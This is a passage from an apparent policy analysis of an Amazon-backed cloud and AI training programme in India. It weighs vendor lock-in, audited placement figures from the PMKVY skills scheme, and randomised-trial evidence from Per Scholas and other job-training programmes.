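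The authority's findings give the complaint some support. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the CMA's final decision, reports that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The authority listed "a lack of transferable skills" among customers' staff as one barrier to switching, though it gave more weight to the fees for moving data and to technical differences between services. India's market may differ, but skills could influence the choice of provider there too. A small company in Salem that can easily hire people trained on AWS, but nobody trained on anything else, will probably choose AWS.

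### Which skills carry over to other clouds

How much this matters depends on how much of the training is useful elsewhere. Most of the technical subjects in re/Start are not specific to Amazon. Linux, Python and relational databases work much the same way on any company's servers, and networking principles are the same everywhere.

Many AWS services also have close equivalents at other cloud providers. *A Comparative Taxonomy and Survey of Public Cloud Infrastructure Vendors* (2017) matches them in a table. Amazon's EC2, which rents out servers, corresponds to Microsoft's Azure Virtual Machines and Google's Compute Engine. AWS Lambda, which runs code without the customer having to manage a server, corresponds to Microsoft's Azure Functions and Google's Cloud Functions. Someone who understands why a business would use one of these services can learn another without starting again.

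Google told the CMA that engineers with certifications from other clouds can easily earn one from Google. Paul Gaynor, an executive at the consulting firm PwC, told CIO Dive, a technology news site, that people who learn with AWS can take their skills to other systems. Both have an interest in saying so, since Google is a distant third in the market and wants engineers to move to its cloud, and Gaynor's job included managing PwC's alliances with other companies. Their view is still plausible for the general subjects.

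Permissions are harder to transfer. Each cloud has its own way of setting which people and programs may use which systems, and many customers told the CMA that these differences made it more expensive to switch clouds or use several. If the support worker in the earlier example of the broken shop website moved to a company using Microsoft's cloud, she could still read the Linux error log and query the database, and she would know to open the connection only to the web server. But she would have to learn where to find that rule, how to write it, and which service records changes to the account.

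The certificate is less transferable than the course because much of the exam covers AWS's own products and pricing. *Cloud Native Software Engineering* (2023) objects more broadly that cloud certifications teach people how to carry out tasks on a platform, such as deploying code to AWS Lambda, but not how to design good software with it. That matters less for a first support job than for a career in engineering.

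The worry about relying on a single supplier is fairly weak for the 10,000 people in the intensive tier, provided Cultus teaches the full re/Start course. Weeks of Linux and networking would help them in many technical jobs, including some outside cloud computing. The worry is stronger for the other 140,000. If their basic lessons mainly describe AWS products, they will learn what Amazon sells but not the general skills they need to apply that knowledge elsewhere.

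The same distinction applied to the agreement with the training directorate, under which AWS planned to teach data annotation with its own product, Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. Learning to label images consistently is useful with any tool, but knowing Ground Truth's menus helps only with Ground Truth. NSDC could reduce the problem cheaply by asking Cultus to have learners repeat one or two exercises on another company's cloud.

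### Oracle and IBM have similar agreements

Oracle, another American technology company, also has this kind of support from Indian public bodies. It planned to train 100,000 of the 500,000 people in its Project Vidya with NSDC. The Tamil Nadu Skill Development Corporation, a state body, had already trained and certified more than 80,000 students under the project by the day it was announced. If those students count towards the 500,000, Oracle had already reached at least 16% of its target.

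In June 2026 Oracle made a further agreement with the skills agency of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state (Oracle, 2026). The agreement offers more than 300 hours of lessons, many on Oracle's own products, such as Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and the programming tool Oracle APEX. A day later, *Big Boost For UP Youth* (Rana, 2026) reported that the same state had agreed with IBM's skills foundation to offer free AI training to 150,000 young people.

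| Programme | Announced | Target | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, NSDC and Cultus | August 2026 | 150,000 in basic lessons and 10,000 in job training, with no deadline | None found |
| Oracle's Project Vidya | February 2025 | 500,000 by 2028, including 100,000 with NSDC | Over 80,000 certified in Tamil Nadu, but no job figures |
| Oracle and Uttar Pradesh | June 2026 | 300,000 by 2029 | Newly announced |
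| IBM and Uttar Pradesh | June 2026 | 150,000 | Newly announced |

These agreements make it harder to argue that the Indian state favours Amazon, since NSDC also works with Oracle. They help individual learners less, because each will usually take one company's course and learn that company's products. A young person in Uttar Pradesh may be able to choose between Oracle's lessons and IBM's, but neither announcement includes evidence about which is more likely to lead to a job.

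## What government records and audits show about earlier Indian schemes

Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY) is the Indian government's main scheme for short job-training courses and the closest official precedent for the cloud and AI programme. The skill ministry started it in July 2015, and NSDC manages most of it. Training partners, many of them private companies, teach the courses and try to find jobs for their trainees, much as Cultus is meant to do. The courses last 200 to 600 hours, about as long as re/Start in India. PMKVY had trained or assessed 16.4 million people by the end of 2025, according to a newspaper article by a management professor in Delhi (Tiwari, 2026, *Viksit Bharat needs skilled India, not just certified India*).

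The comparison has limits. PMKVY's short courses have covered 724 occupations, from tailoring to electronics repair, and most trainees attend a centre in person. Only about 7% of people who earned short-course certificates in the first three phases had a degree, which Indian re/Start partners usually require. The government also pays PMKVY's training partners for each trainee, whereas nobody has disclosed how Cultus earns its money. A commerce graduate on a cloud course may therefore have better or worse prospects than the average PMKVY trainee. PMKVY's record is more useful for judging how the ministry and NSDC count jobs and how well they check the count.

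### How PMKVY records a job

A candidate registers on a government website and takes a course at a training partner's centre. A sector skill council, an industry-led body that sets standards for a group of trades, appoints an agency to test her and certifies her if she passes. The training partner is then responsible for helping her find work. As proof that she has found work, the partner submits documents such as an appointment letter, wage slips or bank statements, or her signed declaration if she is self-employed.

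India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found in *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) that the guidelines never specified which occupations could count as self-employment. People who trained as "self-employed tailors" account for 233,000 recorded placements, a tenth of the total for the first three phases. A declaration of self-employment does not show whether a tailor earns a living from the work or only sews occasionally.

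In phase two, which ran from 2016 to early 2021, training partners received half their payment when trainees enrolled, 30% when they earned certificates and the last 20% for placements. The ministry raised the placement share to 30% in phase three. Tying payment to placements gave partners a reason to find trainees jobs, but also to claim jobs that did not exist, since they supplied the evidence themselves.

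### Why the published placement rates disagree

In July 2026 Jayant Chaudhary told parliament that 2.438 million people had found jobs after short courses in PMKVY's first three phases, which ended in 2022. That is 43% of the 5.689 million people who earned certificates from job-training courses. IANS's *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0* (2026) reported the jobs figure next to a total of 11.1 million certificates, which gives a misleadingly low rate of 22%. About half of those certificates went to people who already had a trade and took a test, sometimes after a brief orientation, to have their skills recognised. The scheme did not aim to find them jobs.

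CAG's placement rate is 41%, based on 2.318 million placements among 5.614 million certified trainees. CAG left out 75,237 people who took a crash course for health workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, which explains the difference between its count of certificates and the minister's. The minister also counted about 120,000 more placements than CAG did. Even if every crash-course trainee had found work, some 45,000 of those placements must have another source, perhaps late entries in the records.

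Both rates exclude people who began a course but never earned a certificate. CAG's tables show 7.137 million people trained on job courses in the same three phases. The placement rate falls to 32% when all of them are counted.

The placement rate among certified trainees also varied widely between phases. It was 17% in phase one, 51% in phase two and 13% in phase three, and nearly nine in ten of all recorded jobs came from phase two. In phase one, the government paid the training money as a reward to people who passed. The rate rose in phase two, when training partners began to earn money for placements. The partners may have tried harder to find jobs, recorded jobs more carefully or invented some. Payment cannot fully explain the changes, however, because the rate fell sharply in phase three, during the pandemic, when placements were worth more to the partners.

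#### The 7% figure

Business Standard's *Only 7% of candidates placed after PMKVY training, shows data* (2026) reports the lowest placement rate. On 28 August 2026, five days after the cloud and AI programme launched, PMKVY's online dashboard showed 200,224 placements among 2.85 million trained people.

The dashboard's 2.85 million trainees are probably almost all from phase four, which had trained 2.709 million people by December 2025, according to Tiwari. The newspaper describes the placement data as covering the scheme's different phases, but the dashboard cannot include all the earlier placements or trainees. The minister's placement total for phases one to three is 12 times as large as the dashboard's, and there were 13.7 million earlier trainees.

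If so, the 7% figure is a poor measure of how many trainees are in work, because the government stopped monitoring placements in phase four. A trainee whose job nobody recorded looks the same in the data as one who is unemployed. The real share in work could be several times higher.

According to IANS, Chaudhary said that phase four does not monitor placements because it lets trainees choose "varied career paths". A placement rate would wrongly count a trainee who goes on to college or an apprenticeship as a failure, but the ministry could have recorded further study as well as jobs. It also stopped monitoring placements only after the recorded rate had fallen from 51% to 13%.

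The government says it now follows people for a year after certification to check whether they are working or studying, so it should be able to publish better employment figures than before. Like the 2026 programme, phase four covers cloud computing and AI, and NSDC could use the same follow-up system for Cultus's graduates.

#### NSDC's other figures

Varshney (2026) reported data from NSDC Academy in Business Standard's Hindi edition. Of the 2.83 million people who enrolled, 23%, or about 650,000, got jobs. Enrolment is similar to the 2.85 million trainees on PMKVY's dashboard, but the number of jobs is more than three times the dashboard's figure, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

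The 23% is also a share of everyone who enrolled, including people who left early. If a fifth of them dropped out, roughly PMKVY's rate, the same number of jobs would equal 29% of those who stayed.

| Records | Jobs | People counted | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMKVY phases 1 to 3, minister's job count | 2.438 million | 5.689 million certified | 43% |
| PMKVY phases 1 to 3, CAG | 2.318 million | 5.614 million certified | 41% |
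| PMKVY phases 1 to 3, CAG | 2.318 million | 7.137 million trained | 32% |
| NSDC Academy, June 2026 | About 650,000 | 2.83 million enrolled | 23% |
| PMKVY dashboard, August 2026 | 200,224 | 2.85 million trained | 7% |

NSDC could report any of these kinds of rate for the cloud and AI programme. A rate based on everyone who enrols in re/Start would be the most useful to people deciding whether to apply, because they cannot know in advance whether they will finish.

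#### Dropouts from IT courses

The dashboard shows that 683,000 of the 3.54 million people who enrolled, or 19%, dropped out. Its dropout figures don't depend on anyone reporting a job. The dropout rate in information technology and related office services was 25.9%, the second highest among the large sectors that Business Standard compared, after media and entertainment at 26.5%.

If re/Start lost learners at the same rate as PMKVY's IT courses, about 7,400 of the 10,000 would finish. Cultus might do better by selecting learners carefully, or worse because its learners have to study full-time at home rather than at a centre. PMKVY's IT courses also include much simpler work than running cloud systems. Still, assuming that all 10,000 will finish would be inconsistent with the ministry's own experience.

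### What the auditors checked

CAG's audit covers the first three phases, on which the government had spent about 93 billion rupees by March 2024. The auditors analysed the scheme's database, read files at the ministry and NSDC, and examined the scheme's work in eight states. They inspected 90 training centres in seven of those states and questioned 1,045 trainees. They did most of this work in the second half of 2022 and examined the data again in 2024. CAG presented the report to parliament on 18 December 2025 (CAG, 2025).

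#### Jobs that employers did not recognise

In Kerala, two training partners claimed to have placed 49 people at three companies. The auditors showed the companies the placement papers. The companies had employed five of these people and said they had not issued the appointment letters and wage slips for the other 44. Kerala's government later recovered 2.2 million rupees from the partners and blacklisted them.

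The cases of these three companies show that a partner could pass the state's checks with false papers that one enquiry to the employer would have exposed. Three companies are too few to estimate how common false claims were across India, and CAG does not present them as a random sample.

In Uttar Pradesh, the central database showed 12,616 placements under the state-run part of the scheme, but the state's own agency had no record of them. In Rajasthan, the database showed 161 placements among 24,321 certified trainees, a rate of 0.7%, compared with 49% in Assam. Differences between the two states' job markets are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The ministry acknowledged problems in transferring data between state and central systems, so some of Rajasthan's trainees may have found jobs that are missing from the database.

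#### Trainees whom nobody could contact

The auditors also emailed a survey to 4,330 people who had earned certificates between 2019 and 2021, using the contact details in the database. More than a third of the emails bounced. They received only 171 replies, and 131 of those came from a single shared address or from addresses belonging to the training partners and centres. That left 40 replies that might have come from trainees, less than 1% of the number surveyed.

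The field for a bank account number was blank, or contained zeros or a similar filler, for 94.5% of the 9.59 million people certified in phases two and three. ThePrint's *Email ID ‘abc@gmail’, ‘111111’ as bank A/C* gives the share as both 94.5% and 95.53%, but the audit's numbers support the lower figure. Among the rest, more than 52,000 people shared an account number with someone else, including 2,106 who all had the same number.

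This does not prove that training partners invented the trainees. The ministry replied that it had made the field optional because of practical difficulties. It paid each person's 500-rupee reward into the bank account linked to their Aadhaar, India's national identity number. By October 2024 it had paid 6.1 million people this way, which is good evidence that most of them exist, though not that they attended a course. Almost 3.5 million others had still not received the money.

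The unusable email addresses are a bigger problem for measuring employment than the missing bank accounts. Without a way to contact former trainees, neither the ministry nor outside researchers can find out who is still working a year later.

#### People who did not meet the entry rules

More than 650,000 certified people were below the minimum age for their occupation when their course began, including 1,142 under-18s with certificates for driving jobs. In occupations that required schooling beyond a certain level, 13% of certified people did not have it, and the database lacked the information for another 11%. Where the rules required an earlier technical qualification, 85% had none.

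The ministry suggested that some of the ages were data errors and that some people had still found the training valuable. The second point is fair for a 17-year-old who learns to sew, but less so for one who earns a driving certificate. In the cloud programme, missing technical knowledge would be a greater risk than age, since a learner who cannot follow the networking lessons gains little from the course.

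PMKVY's short courses were meant for unemployed people and those who had left school or college early. The database did not record whether applicants belonged to either group, so some people recorded as placed may already have had jobs when they enrolled.

#### Closed centres

Four of the 90 centres, three in Bihar and one in Odisha, were closed when the auditors arrived. The database listed two groups as in training that day at one of the Bihar centres, but the state official who came with the auditors said they had finished six months earlier. Bihar's skills agency paid another closed centre 572,000 rupees for four groups even after the auditors had reported it.

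Four in 90 is a small share, and the auditors chose only centres where the records showed training in progress. Attendance was a wider problem. From April 2018, the scheme's steering committee required centres to check attendance by fingerprint or similar means, but only 13% of the job-course groups after that date complied. Cultus teaches online and has no centres to inspect, so NSDC would need login records and lab work to show who attended.

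#### NSDC as an inspector

Some of the auditors' most troubling evidence came from NSDC's own inspections and concerns a branch of PMKVY that certified 1.26 million people on the word of their supposed employers, without training them. Only leading companies were meant to take part. One participant certified 33,493 "employees", though its LinkedIn page listed two to ten staff. Another, a cultural society in Jaipur, supplied press cuttings about its events, including one with the impossible date of 31 February 2020.

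NSDC was supposed to catch such problems by sending inspectors with a phone app that recorded the time and place of each photograph. CAG examined 1,463 of their reports and found no location data in 84% of them. In 80 cases, the same inspector had apparently visited more than one state on the same day. One inspector's reports for 21 February 2020 cover 19 inspections in eight states. The ministry said that several people had shared a login and that head office had uploaded photographs when the network failed. If so, the inspections may have taken place, but the reports could not prove it.

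NSDC also gave about 84% of its training targets to the largest tenth of its partners. Of the 586 largest providers of job courses, 114 had placement rates below 10%. Those 114 certified 588,000 people and placed about 20,000 in jobs. Giving all 10,000 re/Start learners to one company, Cultus, makes its performance easier to follow than that of 6,099 partners, but leaves NSDC with no other provider to compare it with or to send learners to if Cultus does badly.

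These findings cover NSDC's work before 2022, mostly in trades very different from cloud computing. An AWS exam result is also harder to fake than a photograph, because Amazon, not the training partner, runs the exam. NSDC's record matters most for checking whether trainees got jobs, because no outside examiner verifies this and the evidence would again have to come from the company that trained them.

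### What the ministry changed

The ministry blamed the low placement rate on economic uncertainty after Covid-19. The pandemic probably explains much of the fall in phase three, but not the 17% placement rate in phase one, which ended years earlier. In a July 2022 letter to NSDC, the ministry gave another main reason, which was that the scheme had chosen occupations without studying what employers needed. Retail, electronics and clothing accounted for more than 40% of the places on job courses, but under 10% of the need for new workers in the government's own forecast. *Skill Development under PM Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (Choudhary, 2026), a summary for the independent group PRS Legislative Research, lists this mismatch first among the auditor's findings.

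The ministry tightened its controls in phase four. It now checks candidates' identities through Aadhaar and gives each trainer and assessor a unique number. It abolished the branch of the scheme that relied on employers' word and changed the inspection app so that inspectors cannot upload old photographs. By January 2025, 85% of candidates had registered with the biometric attendance system.

The auditors checked some of these promises in October 2024, when phase four had certified 945,000 people. They found more than 272,000 records without an email address and 118,000 people below the minimum age. The regulator for vocational training responded to the age problem in May 2025 by removing most of the age limits.

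Business Standard reported in March 2026 that the government had filed 41 first information reports, the documents with which Indian police open a case, after inspectors raised concerns about PMKVY training centres. Such a report records an accusation and does not establish guilt, and 41 is a small number for a scheme that has used thousands of centres. Still, the filings suggest that the ministry had become more willing to act against its training partners by the time it announced the programme with Cultus.

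### More favourable results

Two official bodies have reached more favourable conclusions about PMKVY. According to Tiwari, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, found that 94% of the employers it surveyed were willing to hire more people from the scheme. The Indian Institute of Public Administration reported that 70.5% of the trainees in its survey had found placements in the field they wanted.

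Tiwari gives no sample sizes and does not explain how either body chose whom to ask, so the results are hard to weigh. Employers who would hire "more" PMKVY trainees had presumably hired some already, so the survey may have missed companies that were disappointed by a trainee or never considered one. An employer can also be willing to hire without having a vacancy. The 70.5% is far above the 41% that CAG found among certified trainees. The most likely explanation is that the institute mainly sampled people who had found work, in which case the result measures whether their jobs suited them. Both findings are still mildly encouraging, since they suggest that employers who know these trainees do not regard the training as worthless.

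The best placement figures come from a scheme run by a different ministry, rural development, for young people in villages. Deen Dayal Upadhyaya Grameen Kaushalya Yojana (DDU-GKY) had trained 1.845 million people by July 2026, and 1.235 million of them had found jobs. Jain (2026), writing in the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal, took these numbers from a minister's reply in parliament, and the article's headline called the result "bumper employment". Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026) reported much the same result but emphasised the trainees without jobs.

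DDU-GKY's placement rate is 67% of those trained, according to administrative records. That is about twice PMKVY's comparable rate of 32% and close to the 65% of certified learners that the World Bank reported for Project AMBER. How useful the 67% figure is depends on how long someone must keep a job to be counted and who confirms it with the employer. Hindustan Times also reported a panel's criticism of the rural institutes that train people to work for themselves. The institutes had "settled" 4.5 million of 6.2 million trainees (73%) in self-employment, which the panel considered too few.

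### What would have happened without the course

Like Amazon's count of jobs, PMKVY's placement rate would not show how many trainees needed the course to find work, even if it were accurate. Suppose 41 of every 100 certified people find work. The course made the difference for six of them if 35 would have found work anyway, or for 26 if only 15 would have. PMKVY's records fit either case because they include nobody who wanted a course and did not get one.

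Placement rates can overstate or understate the effect of training. DDU-GKY's 67% would be unimpressive if most of its trainees came from districts where factories were already hiring. PMKVY's 13% in phase three could hide a real benefit if hardly anyone without training was finding work during the pandemic. PMKVY never recorded who was unemployed at the start, so researchers cannot even use its database to compare trainees' employment before and after their courses.

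In randomised trials, researchers avoid the problem by choosing at random who gets a place and then following everyone who applied. NSDC could easily do the same if more than 10,000 suitable learners apply for re/Start, since it will have to turn some away anyway.

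## What research on job training and online courses has found

Most people who sign up for a free online course never finish it. Full-time training in small groups has a better record, and one American charity, Per Scholas, raised its trainees' earnings for about eight years. These results don't come from the Indian programme, and Per Scholas's training differed from re/Start in several ways.

### How many people finish free online courses

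The basic AWS lessons resemble massive open online courses (MOOCs), which universities and companies have offered to anyone with an internet connection since 2008. On average, about 10% of people who enrol in a MOOC finish it, according to *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026). *MOOCs and Crowdsourcing* (2017) quotes 2015 completion rates for individual courses that range from 0.7% to 52.1%, with a median of 12.6%.

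At the average completion rate, 15,000 of the 150,000 learners in the foundational tier would finish. If Cultus lets only finishers apply for re/Start, it would have three candidates for every two places, and some of them won't be free to study full-time. Cultus may therefore have to take almost everyone who is ready and available, although the programme's targets give it fifteen learners for each place. The completion rate could be higher if the AWS lessons take only an afternoon, since most of these studies cover courses that last weeks.

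The completion rate also depends on whom a provider counts. *What Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) Stakeholders Can Learn From Learning Analytics?* (2016) describes a bioelectricity course on Coursera, a large commercial site for online courses. About 12,700 people registered, 80% of them left before the course began, and 350 earned a certificate. That is under 3% of those who registered, but about 14% of those who remained when the course began. NSDC could report either kind of figure for the basic lessons.

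Some people who leave online courses only wanted to look around. But *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017) cites survey evidence that slightly more than half of learners intend to earn a certificate, and only around 30% of those learners do.

### What raises completion

Completion rates tend to be highest in courses where learners have paid. *Widening Access to Applied Machine Learning with TinyML* (2021) reports on three linked courses about running AI on very small devices. Of those who paid for the certificate track, 59% passed the first course, 55% the second and 44% the third, which was harder. Payment probably attracts people who already mean to finish and also gives learners a reason not to waste their money. A free programme cannot copy this directly. The nearest Indian equivalent is the refundable deposit that SMART Academy charges its re/Start learners.

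Reminders and study tips are much cheaper, but their results have been disappointing. Researchers tested five techniques from behavioural science, such as getting learners to plan when they would study, in a randomised trial across 247 online courses over two and a half years. The techniques had little effect on completion. *A Statistical Test* reanalysed the data to check whether matching techniques to learners would work better. The estimated gain was 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.26, so the true gain could easily be zero.

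Automatic help during the lessons did not keep more people in the course either. *Effects of Automated Interventions in Programming Assignments* (2018) describes an experiment with 5,839 active learners on a live programming course. When someone had spent longer on an exercise than 75% of the other learners, the software showed a message suggesting, for instance, that they take a break or ask for help. Learners who saw these messages asked for help up to 66% more often than those who did not, but were just as likely to drop out. Most who asked for help solved their problem within five minutes. A way to ask questions would make the lessons less frustrating for the graduate in Salem, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that many more people would finish the course.

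Some online courses have higher completion rates than the usual 10% or less. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Science MOOCs for K-12 education* (2025), which covers computing courses for schools, found twelve studies that reported a completion rate. Seven had better rates than usual, and five had similar ones. Seven in twelve probably overstates the share of courses that do better, because people who run a successful course may be more likely to publish its results.

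### Do online certificates help people find work?

*The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) describes the largest experiment on this question, which involved 880,000 people who had just earned a certificate on Coursera. The experiment included only learners who lived in a developing country or had no college degree, and about 90% lived in developing countries. All had completed a course in business, computing, data science or information technology between September 2022 and March 2023.

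Coursera prompted a randomly chosen half of the learners to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profiles and let them do it in two clicks. The other half got no prompt and had to copy a link by hand. In September 2023, the researchers examined the LinkedIn profiles of roughly 40,000 people from both groups who had given Coursera their profile address.

About 17.3% of the people without the prompt had reported a new job, and the prompt raised this by one percentage point. For technology and management jobs, the increase was 1.2 points from 12.7%. Athey and Palikot also express these gains as relative increases of 6% and 9%, which sound larger. The prompt raised the share of people displaying their certificate by 2.8 points. (The paper's abstract says 17 percentage points, but its results show a relative increase of 17%.)

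The researchers used these numbers to estimate the effect of displaying a certificate on people who did so only because of the prompt. It raised their chance of a relevant job by an estimated 36 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 13 to 59. An effect that large is hard to believe for one line on a profile, when only 13% of people found such jobs without the prompt. The calculation assumes that the prompt affected jobs only through the certificate. But the message opened with "Do you want to boost your career?", which may also have led some people to send more applications, so the one-point gain is a safer guide.

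People with the weakest job prospects seem to have benefited most. Athey and Palikot used education and work history to predict who would find a new job. In the bottom third, the prompt added 1.3 percentage points to a rate of 11%. In the top third, it added 0.4 points to a rate of 32%, which could be chance. The margins of error around the two gains overlap, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a Coursera certificate matters more for a commerce graduate in Salem with little else to show a technology employer than for a graduate of a famous engineering college.

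LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of employment because people choose what to put on them. The researchers also counted new positions with the same employer. The prompt might have led some learners to add a job they already had. To check for this, the researchers looked only at jobs that began at least four months after the experiment started. The prompt still appeared to help, although the result for jobs of all kinds was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

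The experiment measured the value of displaying a certificate, not of studying for one, because everyone in it had already finished a course. If 15,000 people finished the basic lessons, and Cultus gave them all certificates and prompted them to display them, a one-percentage-point gain would mean about 150 more people reporting a new job. The prompts would be worthwhile because they cost almost nothing, but 150 people is only 0.1% of 150,000.

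Smaller experiments also suggest that online credentials help a little, but less than traditional ones. In one described by Athey and Palikot, participants choosing between invented candidates were more likely to pick those with MOOC certificates than those with no credential. In two others, researchers sent made-up applications to real employers and found that online degrees improved candidates' chances less than traditional degrees did.

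### Why a trial needs a comparison group

For the intensive tier, the main question is whether the training gets people jobs they would not otherwise have had, rather than whether they finish. Suppose 50% of re/Start trainees find jobs within six months, compared with 40% of similar people who applied but did not get a place. The training then accounts for ten percentage points. With 10,000 trainees, Cultus could report 5,000 jobs, though 4,000 of those trainees would have found work without the training.

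The comparison works only if the untrained people are similar to the trainees. If 25% of all unemployed young people find work in six months, comparing trainees with them would make the course appear to add 25 points, but 15 of those points would come from Cultus picking stronger applicants. Choosing trainees by lottery from applicants who have already passed the selection makes the trained and untrained groups alike on average, even in qualities that are hard to measure, such as determination.

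Per Scholas reported that 87% of graduates from one of its networking courses were in work afterwards, but without a comparison group, this figure can't show how many would have found work anyway. In a randomised trial of its technology training, 81% of people offered a place were in work in the third year, compared with 75% of those not offered one. The estimated effect of the training was therefore six percentage points.

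The trial results include people who dropped out or never turned up, whereas a placement rate among graduates leaves them out. People in the comparison group were free to train elsewhere. In the trial described next, 41% of them got some other help, such as job-search advice or a different course, so the results measure how much better the training was than what people could find for themselves.

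### The first Per Scholas trial

Two randomised trials have tested Per Scholas's own courses in computer repair, networking and technical support at its original site in the Bronx, New York City. Neither tested AWS re/Start, which did not exist when the trials recruited their participants. The charity now teaches re/Start in much the same way, with tests and an interview for entry, so the trials are good evidence about the charity but weaker evidence about Amazon's course.

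*Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire, Freely and colleagues, 2010) reported the earlier trial, the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, which began in 2003 and covered three American organisations that trained people for particular industries. The three recruited 1,286 applicants, including 443 at Per Scholas. Applicants to Per Scholas needed a school-leaving qualification and had to read and do mathematics at the level of a 15- or 16-year-old. Three-quarters were unemployed, and their average age was 33.

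Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that 78% of people who got a place at Per Scholas completed the course. In the second year, people with a place earned an average of $19,343, 32% more than the comparison group's $14,680. They also worked for 8.3 months of that year, compared with 6.9. Over the full two years, the gain in earnings was only 15%, because trainees had earned less while they were studying, and it could be due to chance.

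Across all three organisations, about 70% of trainees and about 60% of the comparison group were employed in a typical month of the second year. The ten-point gap is the same as in the invented example, but both rates are higher.

The trial is not conclusive, because the researchers relied on self-reported earnings and reached only 78% of the Per Scholas participants for the final survey. Maguire and colleagues also found no clear gain among Per Scholas trainees aged 18 to 24, the age group closest to the Indian programme's target. There may have been too few of them to detect a gain, since it was clear for those aged 18 to 26.

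### WorkAdvance and its ten-year follow-up

The later trial, WorkAdvance, was larger and used official earnings records. Four organisations recruited 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013, 690 of them at Per Scholas (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016, *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy*). Applicants had to have a low family income and be out of work or earning less than 15 dollars an hour. Staff then tested and interviewed them to find people who could cope with the course and would suit the industry.

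About two years later, 61% of the Per Scholas group had their current or most recent job in information technology, compared with 20% of those without a place. Their second-year earnings were more than 3,700 dollars, or 26%, higher. The course cost the charity 5,754 dollars per person.

Researchers have now followed people in the WorkAdvance study for ten years, which is rare for a training trial. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study* reports a 20% gain in the sixth year. The evidence summary of November 2025 covers years seven to ten.

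| Year after joining the trial | Average earnings with a Per Scholas place | Average earnings without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | 6%, could be chance |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | 5%, could be chance |

Over the decade, people who got a place earned about 42,000 dollars, or 16%, more than those who did not. That is an excellent return on training that cost less than 6,000 dollars, even if the benefit has now ended. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder, paid for the long-term follow-ups it summarises, but the earnings data come from government records covering 99% of participants.

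The gap narrowed in the ninth year mainly because the comparison group's earnings rose by $3,500. Those people may have caught up as they gained experience. Arnold Ventures notes that the change could also be due to chance, because people's earnings vary more over time, which makes averages less precise. The last two years also fell between 2019 and 2023, when the pandemic disrupted the job market.

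The lasting gain was in pay rather than employment. People with a Per Scholas place were more likely than those without one to have a job in the second and third years, but from the fifth year on the two groups were equally likely to be working. If NSDC follows re/Start graduates, it should ask what they earn as well as whether they have a job, because it could otherwise miss the main benefit.

### Similar training that did less well

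The other three organisations in WorkAdvance followed the same plan as Per Scholas and had weaker results. Towards Employment in Ohio trained people for health care and manufacturing, and Madison Strategies Group in Oklahoma trained them for transport and manufacturing. Both raised participants' earnings modestly by the end of the second year. St. Nicks Alliance in New York, which taught pest control and the removal of environmental hazards, did not raise earnings. By the sixth year, none of the three had an earnings gain that researchers could distinguish from chance.

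Experience explains part of the difference. Per Scholas had taught information technology since 1998, had its own instructors and knew the local employers. Hendra and colleagues found that the organisations took more than a year to get some parts of the plan working, and that in the two newest schemes, later participants did much better than early ones. Cultus is a young company, so its first re/Start groups may have worse results than its later ones.

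The choice of industry also mattered. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) found that Per Scholas trainees moved into occupations where average pay was 45% higher than in the comparison group's occupations. Trainees at St. Nicks Alliance moved into an industry that paid about the same as the jobs they would have had anyway. Cloud computing resembles the Per Scholas case, if beginners in smaller Indian cities can get jobs in it.

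Ordinary retraining usually achieves less. Leung and Pei (2023) used Ohio records to compare unemployed people who enrolled in colleges with similar people who did not. Those who enrolled earned less for two years, then 6% more in the third and fourth years. The researchers matched people on their recorded histories rather than assigning them at random, so unrecorded differences in motivation could have affected the result.

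Year Up, a longer and more expensive American programme, has had better results for young people. Participants aged 18 to 24 take six months of classes in technology or finance and then do a six-month internship with a local employer. In a trial with 2,544 participants in eight cities, the programme raised average earnings in the seventh year by 8,251 dollars, or 30%, according to Arnold Ventures (2026). Katz and colleagues put its net cost at 23,135 dollars per person, about four times what WorkAdvance cost at Per Scholas. The launch coverage of the Indian programme mentions no internship.

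Nobody yet knows whether Per Scholas can repeat its success outside the Bronx. Arnold Ventures' *RCT evaluation of the Per Scholas workforce training program* describes a new trial with 1,400 people in Washington, D.C. and Columbus, Ohio. The grant runs until 2027, and the main measure is earnings in the third year. The trial will be especially relevant to India because it tests the training on a larger scale and in new places.

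### What made the training work

WorkAdvance had five parts, and the Indian programme has announced something for four of them.

| Part | WorkAdvance | India's 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Tests and interviews | Learners must show "readiness", but Cultus has not said how |
| Preparation for work | Career coaching and practical support | CV and interview coaching are a normal part of re/Start |
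| Technical training | 15 weeks at Per Scholas, towards an industry certificate | AWS re/Start, towards an AWS Certification |
| Finding a job | Staff with close links to employers | Interviews with local employers and a hackathon, but no named employers |
| Help after starting work | Coaching, advice on the next job, help after losing one | Not in the launch coverage |

Katz and colleagues tried to work out which parts of the programmes mattered most, including whether the gains came from selection and job-finding, with the lessons adding little. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies provided a rough test because they at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. Staff found that this worked poorly and switched to training first, after which results improved. The improvement suggests that the lessons mattered but does not prove it, because the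 organisations were also gaining experience at the time.

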